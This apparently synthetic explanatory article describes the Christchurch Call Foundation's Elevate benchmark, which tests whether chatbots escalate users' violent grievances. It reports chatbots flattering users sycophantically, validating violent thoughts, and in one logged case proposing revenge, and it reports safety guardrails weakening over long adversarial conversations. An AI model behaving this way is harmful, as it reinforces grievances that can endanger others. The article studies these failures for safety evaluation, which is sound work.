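# The Christchurch Call Foundation's research on whether AI chatbots push people toward violence

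## The Christchurch Call Foundation and the question it asks about chatbots

The Christchurch Call Foundation is a charity in Wellington, New Zealand, that brings governments, technology companies and civil society groups together to get terrorist and violent extremist material off the internet. It has since begun studying what AI chatbots do when a user starts exploring violent ideas or arrives angry at someone. The foundation worked with Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit, to build a test called Elevate and run it on 11 chatbots.

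Nina Jankowicz presented the foundation's research in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026), published on 18 November in her newsletter The Wayfinder, where she usually writes about disinformation and deepfake sexual abuse. She interviewed Mackenzie Rice, the foundation's principal strategic adviser. Jankowicz wrote that millions of people now treat chatbots as confidants and stand-in therapists, and that some of them will bring a grievance. She wanted to know what happens to those people, and whether they can end up radicalized to violence.

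Elevate addresses only the first of these two questions. It records how chatbots reply to simulated users, which are AI systems or scripts that play the human side of a conversation. A bad result shows that a chatbot reinforced a violent idea, but not that a real person would have accepted it. Much of the disagreement about this research stems from that limitation.

Jankowicz also described the risk as one that almost nobody else is measuring, which is close to right. One exception is the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organization that has studied online radicalization for more than a decade and published its own method a few months earlier. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) assesses both general-purpose chatbots and companion chatbots, which developers design for friendship, romance or emotional support. It covers antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate.

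### From a livestreamed attack to AI safety

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch during prayers. He killed 51 people, injured dozens more and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. Rachel Wolbers (2024) writes in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* that the gunman had planned for the broadcast to go viral and that it did, with platforms including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Reddit removing millions of copies in the first 24 hours.

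Two months later, in Paris, New Zealand's prime minister Jacinda Ardern and France's president Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call to Action. It consists of 25 commitments by governments and online service providers to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. *Christchurch Call*, a page by New Zealand's foreign ministry, describes the commitments as voluntary. Canada, the United Kingdom, the European Commission, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter were among the first adopters, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations*.

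Members of the Call also wrote a Crisis Response Protocol to help governments and companies coordinate quickly after an attack with an online component, so that the attacker's material does not spread. The protocol helped them take down livestream footage of a 2022 mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*.

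The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call at a summit in Paris in November 2023, along with the chat platform Discord and the video site Vimeo. The leaders and companies there declared that terrorists would inevitably weaponize advanced AI unless safeguards prevented it. One big concern at the time was still terrorist content. Platforms catch known terrorist videos by sharing hashes, digital fingerprints that let one company recognize a file another has already found, but an image or video newly generated by AI has no hash on record.

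The two companies promised to report publicly and regularly on their efforts, but Scott Nover pointed out in *Call to crack down on terrorist content* that they face no real consequences if they fall short. Axios went further and wrote that members have virtually no reporting requirements, so a company can cut its moderation staff and still take credit for signing. Only Google and Microsoft appeared in the Call's progress report for that summit. Bridie Witton (2023) reported in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* that Macron nevertheless criticized Google, along with Meta, for not attending.

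The video of the Christchurch livestream was one recording that people copied, and platforms could find and delete the copies. A chatbot, by contrast, writes new replies for each user, and nobody else is there to see them, argue with them or report them. Paul Ash, the foundation's chief executive, says in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026) that fewer of the checks and balances of other platforms apply when radicalization moves into private conversations with AI.

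Ash led the Call's secretariat while it was still part of the New Zealand government. He now leads the foundation, which runs programs on AI safety, violent misogyny, and platform design and algorithms. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) treats the benchmark as a continuation of the earlier work because experts designed its evaluation criteria and its scenarios draw on open-source intelligence (publicly available material).

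### Who pays for the foundation and who belongs to the Call

Until 2024 the Call was based in New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government had paid for most of its day-to-day running, according to a statement by Ardern reproduced in RNZ's *Christchurch Call to continue as charity* (2024). In May of that year Christopher Luxon and Macron announced the new foundation in *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* and said that New Zealand's taxpayers would stop funding the Call on 30 June. By then 56 governments and 19 online service providers had joined, and the wider community included 13 partner organizations and over 50 civil society groups. Ardern became its unpaid patron.

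Some critics thought the decision was political, because Ardern's party had lost the 2023 election badly. Others took it as a sign that the industry had lost interest. Wolbers agreed that there was some truth in both views but welcomed the change. She expected charities and companies such as Meta and Microsoft to pay, and she thought companies would take the project more seriously if they had money in it. She also gave a reason for caution, noting that Meta had given more than $280 million to its Oversight Board, where she used to work, and had carried out the board's recommendations 71% of the time.

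The grants on public record come from philanthropy and one government. The Hewlett Foundation's *Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a two-year grant of $1 million for general running costs, awarded in September 2024 and now ended. The Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* shows a one-year grant from December 2024 and a two-year grant from March 2026. Public funding soon resumed, with Canada's public safety ministry contributing about 1.37 million Canadian dollars between October 2025 and March 2028, according to Public Safety Canada's *Supporting the Christchurch Call community to eliminate TVEC online* (TVEC stands for terrorist and violent extremist content).

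These entries do not account for all of the foundation's income. In the year to 31 March 2025 it took in about 3.7 million New Zealand dollars and spent about 2.3 million, according to the New Zealand Charities Register. Hewlett's whole grant was worth about 1.6 million New Zealand dollars at the time, so more than half of that year's income came from elsewhere. Luxon and Macron had mentioned pledges from philanthropic donors and from members of the Call, which include companies, but did not name the members that had pledged.

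The makers of the best-known chatbots belong to the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic have been members since 2023. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Twitter adopted the commitments in 2019, before today's chatbots existed. Facebook and Twitter, now Meta and X, were still members in January 2025, when Ash discussed both in The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025). Elevate therefore tests products made by some of the foundation's supporters.

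Other ties run through joint projects:

- Microsoft pledged $500,000 for research under the Call's Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, according to OpenMined, its partner in the work. The research concerns recommendation engines, the systems that choose what a user sees next, and not chatbots.
- The foundation works with ROOST, a consortium that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed to build open-source safety tools. Canada's grant pays for part of that work.
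- Byron Kaye (2026), in *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, reported in April on talks between the Call and ThroughLine, a startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire to direct users in crisis to helplines. ThroughLine would develop a chatbot for people who show signs of extremism, and the Call would give guidance.

These connections could bias the foundation in either direction. Companies can leave the Call whenever they like, which gives the foundation a reason not to embarrass them. But it also has some reason to find that the problem is large, because donors support it out of worry about extremism and the ThroughLine project would have it advising on a remedy for the problem its benchmark measures. None of this is evidence that anyone tilted the results. The best protection is for people outside the foundation to check the test themselves. In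 *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Rice and Ben Windeler, who leads digital strategy at Digital Public Square, invite researchers to ask for the evaluation data and tools.

### What the foundation set out to measure

Rice told Jankowicz that when the foundation began its work on AI, much of the existing safety research on terrorism dealt with operational misuse, meaning help with planning attacks, producing propaganda or developing weapons. The usual word for this is uplift, practical help that makes an attack easier than it would be with ordinary sources such as web search. A chatbot that gives out a stadium's street address provides no uplift, because any map has the address, but one that finds and corrects a mistake in an attacker's plan provides a good deal of it.

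Rice considers the work on uplift critical, but she and her colleagues were curious about an earlier stage, when a person's motive to do harm is still developing. At that stage they feared radicalization to violence, the process by which a person comes to see violence for a cause as justified and may become willing to commit it. For example, a man might lose his job, blame immigrants, and spend some months among people who agree with him until he thinks of an attack on immigrants as self-defense.

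By that point he has become a violent extremist, someone who supports or uses violence in the name of an ideology. This definition does not depend on how unusual a person's opinions are. Someone who marches every weekend to stop all immigration is not a violent extremist, but someone who holds up the Christchurch gunman as an example to follow is, even if he never touches a weapon. Ash made a similar distinction in The Spinoff between extreme views in general and those that advocate violence or dehumanizing behavior.

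Deciding what a chatbot should do at this earlier stage is harder than deciding how it should handle a request for a bomb recipe. Complaints about a boss, an ex-wife or the government are ordinary speech, and most people who make them are no danger to anyone. Jankowicz told Rice that critics of online safety work would object that some users are only venting. Rice accepted the difficulty. People agree less about what counts as harm as one moves from attack planning toward the wide end of what she called the radicalization funnel, and she said the foundation's own experts had disagreed too.

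This aim is also in some tension with the events that Windeler and Rice cite as reasons for the project. They start with the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose perpetrator allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and mention attacks in Finland and Florida in which AI may have been used for the same purpose. As described, these cases involve planning, so they bear more directly on uplift than on how someone comes to want an attack.

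The foundation needed a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules, to compare chatbots. Elevate uses multi-turn conversations, in which the user and the chatbot exchange several messages and each answer has to fit what came before. For example, a user might ask for a pancake recipe, then say that she has no eggs, and then ask what to do about a diabetic guest.

Conversation length matters because it can affect a chatbot's guardrails, which are the training, filters or rules meant to stop it from giving harmful answers, such as a threatening letter to the user's neighbor. Windeler and Rice note that guardrails can break down in longer conversations, and they found few studies of long conversations on themes linked to violent extremism. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request at the first message but complies by the tenth could pass a test made of single questions.

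Researchers disagree about where the main danger lies. The foundation's work is based on the view that it can start in conversation, when a chatbot feeds a grievance before the user has any plan to act. Others are more concerned about practical help to attackers. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organization that tracks terrorist use of technology, counts more than 30 public cases of AI acting as an operational assistant. Uri Klempner's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (2026) argues that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has. A more skeptical view is that chatbots mostly accompany people already heading toward violence. This view draws some support from an article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, whose author knew of only one confirmed case in which a chatbot had aided someone's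 self-radicalization toward political violence.

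## How a chatbot could draw a person toward violence

The foundation argues that a chatbot could draw a person toward violence even if he never asks for anything dangerous. Safeguards against misuse screen for forbidden requests, such as instructions for a weapon. If a chatbot's replies leave an angry person angrier and surer of whom to blame, he can move closer to violence even when every filter on weapons and attack planning works. Rice told Jankowicz that one of her team's first hypotheses concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good judgment. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might call a dull poem brilliant because its author seems to hope it is.

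The number of users strengthens the case. ChatGPT alone had reached 1 billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). If it affected only one user in a million, that would still be 1,000 people. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* makes the boldest version of the claim, citing a lawsuit against Google and arguing that chatbots can start radicalization as well as assist it.

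Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, set out how this might happen in an article for GNET. Varga trains law enforcement officers in counterterrorism for the US government. He argues that his field treats a chatbot as an instrument, which an extremist picks up for a purpose, and overlooks that it can also be an environment, which shapes a person's grievance with nobody directing it. He proposes five mechanisms:

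- Sycophantic validation: the chatbot agrees with a grievance instead of testing it.
- Parasocial bonding: the user becomes attached to the chatbot as if it were a friend or partner.
- Incremental normalization: each extreme remark that goes unchallenged becomes the starting point for the next.
- Invisibility: the conversation is private, so nobody notices the change in time to step in.
- Perceived autonomy of beliefs: the chatbot echoes the user's own words and reasoning, so he takes the resulting beliefs for his own.

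Varga writes that some of these are based on documented properties of AI systems and how people use them, while others extend older theories of radicalization, threat assessment and influence. He does not say which are which, but he cites research on AI systems or their users only for sycophantic validation and parasocial bonding. He has a commercial interest in the subject, since his firm developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI for signs of radicalization.

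### One grievance, three replies

Suppose a dairy farmer loses his herd to a cull that the agriculture ministry ordered after a disease outbreak. He tells a chatbot that officials are wiping out people like him on purpose and will only listen once somebody frightens them.

The chatbot might tell the farmer that he sees the situation clearly, that the ministry has been at war with farmers for years and that polite protest has never got them anything. The farmer had not mentioned a war or given up on protest. The chatbot introduced both ideas, which make violence easier to justify. This is ideological escalation, in which a chatbot endorses or introduces ideas that move the user further toward ideologically motivated violence. Avoiding it is one of the criteria in Elevate.

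If the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject and gives him a helpline number, it doesn't escalate the situation. But he still believes his theory about the ministry, and he may take it to someone who agrees with him.

The chatbot could also acknowledge the farmer's feelings but dispute the blame. It might write that losing animals he raised for 20 years is terrible, and that he has good reason to be angry if the compensation is late. It could then point out that the order covered every farm in the district, so it isn't evidence that anyone singled out people like him. It could add that frightening officials would hurt people and wouldn't bring back his cows. It might end by asking whether he has appealed the valuation.

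Sympathy for the person is easily confused with agreement with his theory. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested this with simulated users whose distress was tied to a delusion, each matched with one who was distressed but not deluded. In one comparison, a model recognized the risk and intervened for the user without the delusion, but validated self-harm as meaningful when the delusion was present. The chatbot faces a similar task with the farmer, although his theory is not a clinical delusion.

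In real conversations, chatbots have given much worse replies than the agreeing one above. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In 82 messages, users voiced violent thoughts about others. The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind those thoughts in 59.6% of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they encouraged it, with a third of cases in the introduction and a chart but 17% in the main text. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

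Nobody can tell from this sample how common such replies are. The participants came forward because they felt a chatbot had harmed them, their logs showed signs of delusion, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

### Agreement

Sycophancy can only do what Varga describes if chatbots side with people who are in the wrong and their agreement changes what those people think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts and counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

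Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had found the poster at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Another 6,560 prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that took an explicit side, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time, but the typical model took a side on only 1,432 of those prompts, so the share endorsed across the full set was much smaller. The tests are more than a year old, having run from March to August 2025, according to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title.

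The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found them at fault, then read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. They were also 28% and 21% less willing, respectively, to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

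In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. Participants whose chatbot agreed with them were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot disapproved. In letters to the other party, half of the first group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the second.

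The comparison had no neutral condition, a weakness that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the live chats, the chatbot that did not flatter people was instructed to treat their conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may therefore exist because criticism made people humbler, not because agreement made them more stubborn.

Research on political views is closer to the foundation's subject than research on quarrels between friends. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. However, the researchers had made these chatbots unusually agreeable or disagreeable, and Conlon and Schwardmann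 point out that standard models had no such effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best evidence against the simple explanation that flattery makes people extreme. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with someone else and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, chatted with an ordinary chatbot or chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

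The ordinary chatbot flattered users, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favored the user's leaning than when it opposed it. Yet users who started on opposite sides ended up closer together than people who decided alone, by a small 0.22 standard deviations. Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but did not drive people further apart than they would have been without AI. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected chatbots to widen the gap.

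Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence to users expecting some flattery, discounting it and keeping the useful information. That seems plausible for someone choosing an investment, but someone with a grudge has more reason to believe flattery, and the experiment did not test such people. The convergence was also weaker among people who rarely used AI, perhaps because they had not learned what to discount.

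### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers commonly refine a chatbot by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies the reward model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone in this process asking for flattery. Suppose raters compare pairs of otherwise equally good replies and choose the one that takes their side 55 times out of 100. The reward model learns to score such replies higher, and training then pushes the chatbot to take the user's side in every conversation, including the farmer's. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants did rate agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and some described the flattering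 chatbot as objective or fair.

This pressure need not make chatbots more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, they found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. Their participants also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so people seem to like a chatbot that is on their side only up to a point.

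### Reliance on a private confidant

A chatbot's agreement probably influences users more when they trust it. Varga compares an emotionally attached user to an intelligence source whose handler builds rapport, learns his weaknesses and gradually cuts him off from other influences. Varga's example is the man who attacked Windsor Castle in 2021 after exchanging about 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot that he treated as a partner.

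Moore and colleagues found such attachments in all 19 of their chat logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people already having a long, absorbing conversation may have been more inclined to turn romantic.

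Attachment to a chatbot can lead toward violence only if the user gives more weight to what the chatbot says than to what other people say, and the chatbot supports the user's grievance. A lonely man attached to a chatbot that keeps telling him to phone his sister is probably better off for the attachment.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews the United Kingdom's terrorism laws for the government, warned in his annual report of July 2025 that terrorist chatbots could radicalize people in a new way. He based the warning on the popularity of sex chatbots. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, explains that Hall meant chatbots that terrorists build to draw users into extremism, not general assistants such as ChatGPT. Hall had tested the idea on Character.ai, an app where users create AI characters and talk to them. A character whose creator described it as a senior Islamic State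 commander tried to recruit him.

Allen thought someone probably made the character as satire or provocation. He found little evidence that terrorist chatbots exist, and noted that a user would have to look for one, which suggests an existing interest in extremism. He also doubted that we can infer much about the prospects of AI terrorism from the popularity of AI romance. He still thought the warning was reasonable, because extremists adopt new technology quickly and criminals have already built chatbots for fraud. Hall's scenario requires a terrorist with a plan, but the foundation is worried about what may happen without one.

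### Nobody there to disagree

Most people who hold radical views never act on them, which Varga attributes partly to resistance from family, friends and colleagues. The farmer's wife might tell him that the neighbors lost their cows too. If he talks instead to a chatbot that always agrees with him, he hears no objection. ISD describes a similar danger as a closed loop.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a comparable pattern among people who develop delusions while using chatbots. It reports that most cases begin with ordinary use, after which the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs and the person gradually drifts into delusion. It adds that research has not yet established that chatbots cause the illness.

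Cheng and colleagues found a subtler form of the same effect. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider that person's point of view. The user then meets no disagreement and gets fewer reminders that the other side has reasons.

All of this depends on the chatbot replacing other people. If the farmer still has breakfast with his wife every morning, the chatbot is only one of several influences on him. Privacy, which Varga lists as a separate mechanism, makes it less likely that someone will notice and intervene, but it doesn't persuade anyone. The company that runs the chatbot may also notice despite the privacy. Varga recounts that OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack.

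### Arguments and precedents

A person with a vague resentment can ask a chatbot to explain it, and the chatbot can draw on a great deal of history, statistics and political theory. Within a minute, the farmer could have a list of times governments mistreated farmers. The one-sided selection could mislead him even if each item is accurate. This possibility is not among Varga's five mechanisms, but it has better experimental support than some of them. Rathje and colleagues found that it was the one-sided choice of facts that changed people's views, while validation mainly made the conversation more pleasant.

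Information can also bring people's views closer together. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, this happened more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. So a chatbot's arguments are dangerous only when they mostly favor one side and the user does not look elsewhere.

Users may have trouble noticing that a selection is one-sided. People in the political experiments considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This lends some support to Varga's idea that users think they came up with the resulting beliefs themselves. He thinks it may be the most important of his mechanisms in practice, because programs that help people leave extremism usually teach them to recognize and reject an outside influence. But the experiments tested only whether people noticed a slant, not whether they believed they had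 thought of an idea themselves.

### Long conversations

Varga's incremental normalization takes time. The farmer says on Monday that officials are callous, on Thursday that they are enemies, and a week later that enemies deserve what they get. He never has to take a large step. Varga borrows from an older theory that people who make small commitments go on to larger ones to stay consistent with themselves. This can work with a chatbot only if the chatbot leaves each remark unchallenged, and if either the conversation is long or the system retains something from one conversation to the next.

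There is reasonable evidence that chatbots become more permissive as a conversation continues. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at the start, but only 15% to 44% of the time deep into very long conversations with a persistently adversarial user. The results may differ for an angry person who is not trying to defeat the guardrails. Chatbots also often become more sycophantic with more context, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025).

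OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025, when it wrote that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. It later reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 16% where users might harm others and by 50% where they might harm themselves. It also began keeping short notes on serious warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. In tests that spread the signs of harm to others over several conversations, safe replies improved by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates with these gains, so the amount of remaining risk is unclear. An improvement of 16% could mean a rise from 50% to 58% or from 80% to 93%.

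Models also differ from one another. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes four ways models behave as a simulated user's delusions grow worse, and *DelusionEval* (2026) found wide differences among models released this year. So a weakness measured in one chatbot may be much smaller in another.

### From attitudes to violence

Each of these steps is plausible, and there is good experimental evidence for sycophancy. But the experiments measured how strongly people felt they were right, how extreme their opinions were and what they did with small sums of money. None measured violence, and no ethics board would approve an experiment that tried to persuade angry people to commit it. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to protect their participants, and most of the studies tested a brief exchange rather than months of reliance on a chatbot.

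The theory therefore extrapolates far beyond its evidence. In the live experiment, a chatbot's agreement raised people's sense of being right by about one point on a seven-point scale, in disputes over things like leaving someone out. Terrorism also differs from these disputes because people who hold extremist opinions almost never act on them, so a shift in opinion is a poor guide to how many more people would turn to violence. Varga himself writes that the evidence from recent attacks "does not prove a single causal pathway".

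## How the Elevate benchmark works and what it found

Elevate tests only the chatbot's half of the conversation, to avoid experimenting on angry people. Judges decide whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable. Windeler and Rice described the method while their teams were still scoring conversations, so some details may have changed. Ash wrote on 13 October that the foundation would share the benchmark within a few weeks, and Rice discussed it with Jankowicz in November.

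Searches in early December 2026 did not find the names, versions or scores of the 11 chatbots, the test dates, the number of scenarios and conversations, two of the three scoring criteria, the comparison of human and AI judges, or the recommendations. The benchmark's design, which determines how the scores can be interpreted, is better documented.

### From scenario to conversation

Each test starts with a scenario, a prompt resembling a message that someone vulnerable to radicalization might send. The team bases these prompts on open-source intelligence. According to Windeler and Rice, the resulting conversations involve glorifying terrorist attacks, building arguments for violent extremism, or justifying violence as a response to an ideological grievance.

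A panel then checks whether the scenarios are accurate. It includes researchers, as well as practitioners who work directly with people leaving violent extremism. Practitioners may catch mistakes that a researcher would miss. For example, someone who has spent years talking to former neo-Nazis might point out that a newcomer would never announce his views so bluntly, or would start with a joke. Even with this review, the simulated users may not be realistic enough.

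Next, the simulated user talks to the chatbot. Windeler and Rice write that they use AI to simulate the conversations, but they don't say how much freedom the simulated user has. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a comparable test for delusions, describes one way to simulate a user. In that study, researchers gave the language model Kimi K2 written instructions for playing a user in a difficult personal conversation. Research assistants then copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand, turn by turn.

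When the simulated user improvises like this, two chatbots can start from the same message and soon end up in different conversations. Suppose both receive the dairy farmer's complaint that officials are wiping out people like him. One disputes this, and the farmer argues back. The other agrees, and he moves on to what the officials deserve. By the fifth message, the second chatbot has a harder job because of its own earlier replies. The same chatbot can also answer the same message differently on two occasions. A single run of each scenario would therefore be an unreliable basis for comparing products.

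*LLM Spirals of Delusion* used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence the next. That makes the test cleaner, but it also removes the memory that many users have switched on. Elevate's judges likewise score each conversation separately. If the farmer's remarks harden over three weeks of short chats, each chat might pass even though the whole series would worry a reader.

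Results can also depend on which version of a product researchers test. A company can add instructions and filters to its consumer app that are absent when a developer connects to the same model directly. This difference was the main variable in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which compared the same models in different environments. A score for "ChatGPT" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers used the app or connected to the model directly.

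### Exploration and expression

Elevate has two types of scenario. In an exploration scenario, the user mainly wants information about extremist ideas or acts. In an expression scenario, the user mainly voices a grievance. Rice told Jankowicz that the two types test different abilities.

Exploration scenarios test whether a model detects a risk that should lead it to refuse or to give only part of an answer. For example, a user might ask how a terrorist group recruited its members and then what its leaders believed, both reasonable questions for a student. He might then say that they had the right idea and ask for the most convincing case for their attacks. A good chatbot would connect that request with the remark before it. It could keep explaining the group's history but decline to write the argument.

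In an expression scenario, the user may not ask for anything the chatbot should refuse. The farmer has lost his herd and wants someone to listen. The benchmark tests whether the chatbot can reply without escalating his grievance, which depends on the reply's tone and content.

Because the two abilities are so different, an overall failure rate could hide which one a chatbot is worse at. Suppose one chatbot fails 10% of exploration scenarios and 50% of expression scenarios, while another fails 30% of each. If the test has equal numbers of both types, each chatbot has an overall failure rate of 30%. But the first is fairly good at spotting risky questions, and its maker would mainly need to fix how it responds to angry people.

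Real conversations will often mix the two types. The farmer might complain for ten minutes and then ask about people who have attacked government offices. Rice described each type by what it is "primarily" about, which allows for mixed conversations.

Neither task, as Rice described it, would catch a chatbot that is too cautious. A chatbot that refused every question about extremism would do perfectly on the exploration scenarios but be useless to students, journalists and content moderators. Testers can detect excessive caution by including harmless conversations that resemble the risky ones, much as *Lost in Delusion* did with its matched users. Windeler and Rice do not mention such conversations in their account of the design. The missing criteria may deal with excessive refusals in some other way, and Rice did mention reframing what a user has said as an alternative to refusing.

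### What counts as a failure

The foundation chose its scoring criteria through online and in-person workshops with governments, civil society groups, researchers and technology platforms from the Christchurch Call community. Rice told Jankowicz that the three criteria cover the areas where participants agreed most.

She called the first criterion, avoiding ideological escalation, the baseline. A chatbot can fail it by endorsing a violent idea or by introducing one. If the farmer writes that officials will only listen once somebody frightens them and the chatbot agrees, it has endorsed the idea. If he only complains about the cull and the chatbot suggests that officials listen better when they are frightened, it has introduced the idea.

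This criterion is fairly easy to meet. A chatbot that ignored the farmer's remark about frightening people and asked how many cows he lost would pass, because it would have neither endorsed nor introduced violence, although most people would want it to address the remark. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots seldom discouraged violence. Rice's word "baseline" suggests that the other criteria require more.

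Choosing criteria by consensus makes the results harder to dismiss. If a chatbot fails a standard that governments, companies and civil society groups all support, its maker can't easily blame one group's politics. But consensus tends to leave out the hardest questions, such as how firmly a chatbot should push back against someone who is probably just venting. The process also gave a say to platforms, which have an interest in criteria that their own products can meet. There is no sign that they weakened the standard, but publishing the proposals that the workshops rejected would help outsiders judge whether they did.

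### How the judges decide

Human judges read each conversation and decide whether the chatbot failed. The judges sometimes disagreed, and Rice told Jankowicz that a chatbot fails a scenario when a majority of them fail it.

The rule for combining the judges' votes can change the results a great deal. Suppose three judges score a conversation independently, and each has a 40% chance of failing it. The conversation has about a 6% chance of failing if all three judges must fail it (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), 35% if a majority must, and 78% if one is enough.

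The table repeats the calculation for conversations that are more clear-cut.

| Chance that each judge fails the conversation | At least one of three fails it | A majority fails it | All three fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

A majority rule works well when nearly all experts would agree. If nearly every expert would fail a conversation, requiring a unanimous vote to fail it would still let it pass 27% of the time, compared with only 3% under a majority rule. If nearly every expert would pass a conversation, it would still fail 27% of the time if one judge's vote were enough to fail it. So the foundation's majority rule seems sensible. It helps less with borderline conversations, where the outcome still depends heavily on which experts are judging.

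These figures assume that the judges decide independently. Judges who trained together or share a profession may make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them helps less. If three judges always agreed, all three rules would give the same result as a single judge.

A majority verdict also discards information about how close the vote was. Two chatbots could each fail 20 conversations out of 100, one by unanimous votes and the other by votes of two to one. Their failure rates would be the same, even though the first had clearly done something wrong and the second had mostly done things that experts disagree about. Publishing the votes along with the verdicts would show how much disagreement there was over each chatbot.

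Small gaps between chatbots' scores could easily be due to chance in a test of that size. A chatbot that fails 20 conversations out of 100 could plausibly have a true failure rate from about 13% to 29%. One that fails 26 would rank lower, but the test would not have shown that it is worse.

Failure rates for whole conversations are also hard to compare with those for single replies. Suppose each reply has a 3% chance of being bad enough to fail a conversation, regardless of what came before. The failure rate would be 3% in a test of single replies but 26% in a test of ten-reply conversations, because the chatbot has ten chances to fail. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* instead graded every turn for how often a behavior such as sycophancy appeared and how strong it was. That method can distinguish a chatbot that is sycophantic once from one that is sycophantic throughout. But a judge who reads the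 whole conversation can more easily notice a slow drift in which no single reply looks alarming.

### Human and AI judges

Windeler and Rice also planned to have AI systems score the conversations and to compare those scores with the human ones, always treating the experts' judgment as the standard. Reading thousands of long conversations about violence is slow and unpleasant, and companies release new models so often that human scores can soon be out of date. If an AI judge's scores reliably matched the experts', the foundation could retest each new model within days.

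Agreement rates can be misleading. If experts failed 10 out of 100 conversations, an AI judge that passed all 100 would agree with them 90% of the time but catch none of the failures. A useful comparison would include how many of the experts' failures the AI judge caught and how many acceptable conversations it wrongly failed.

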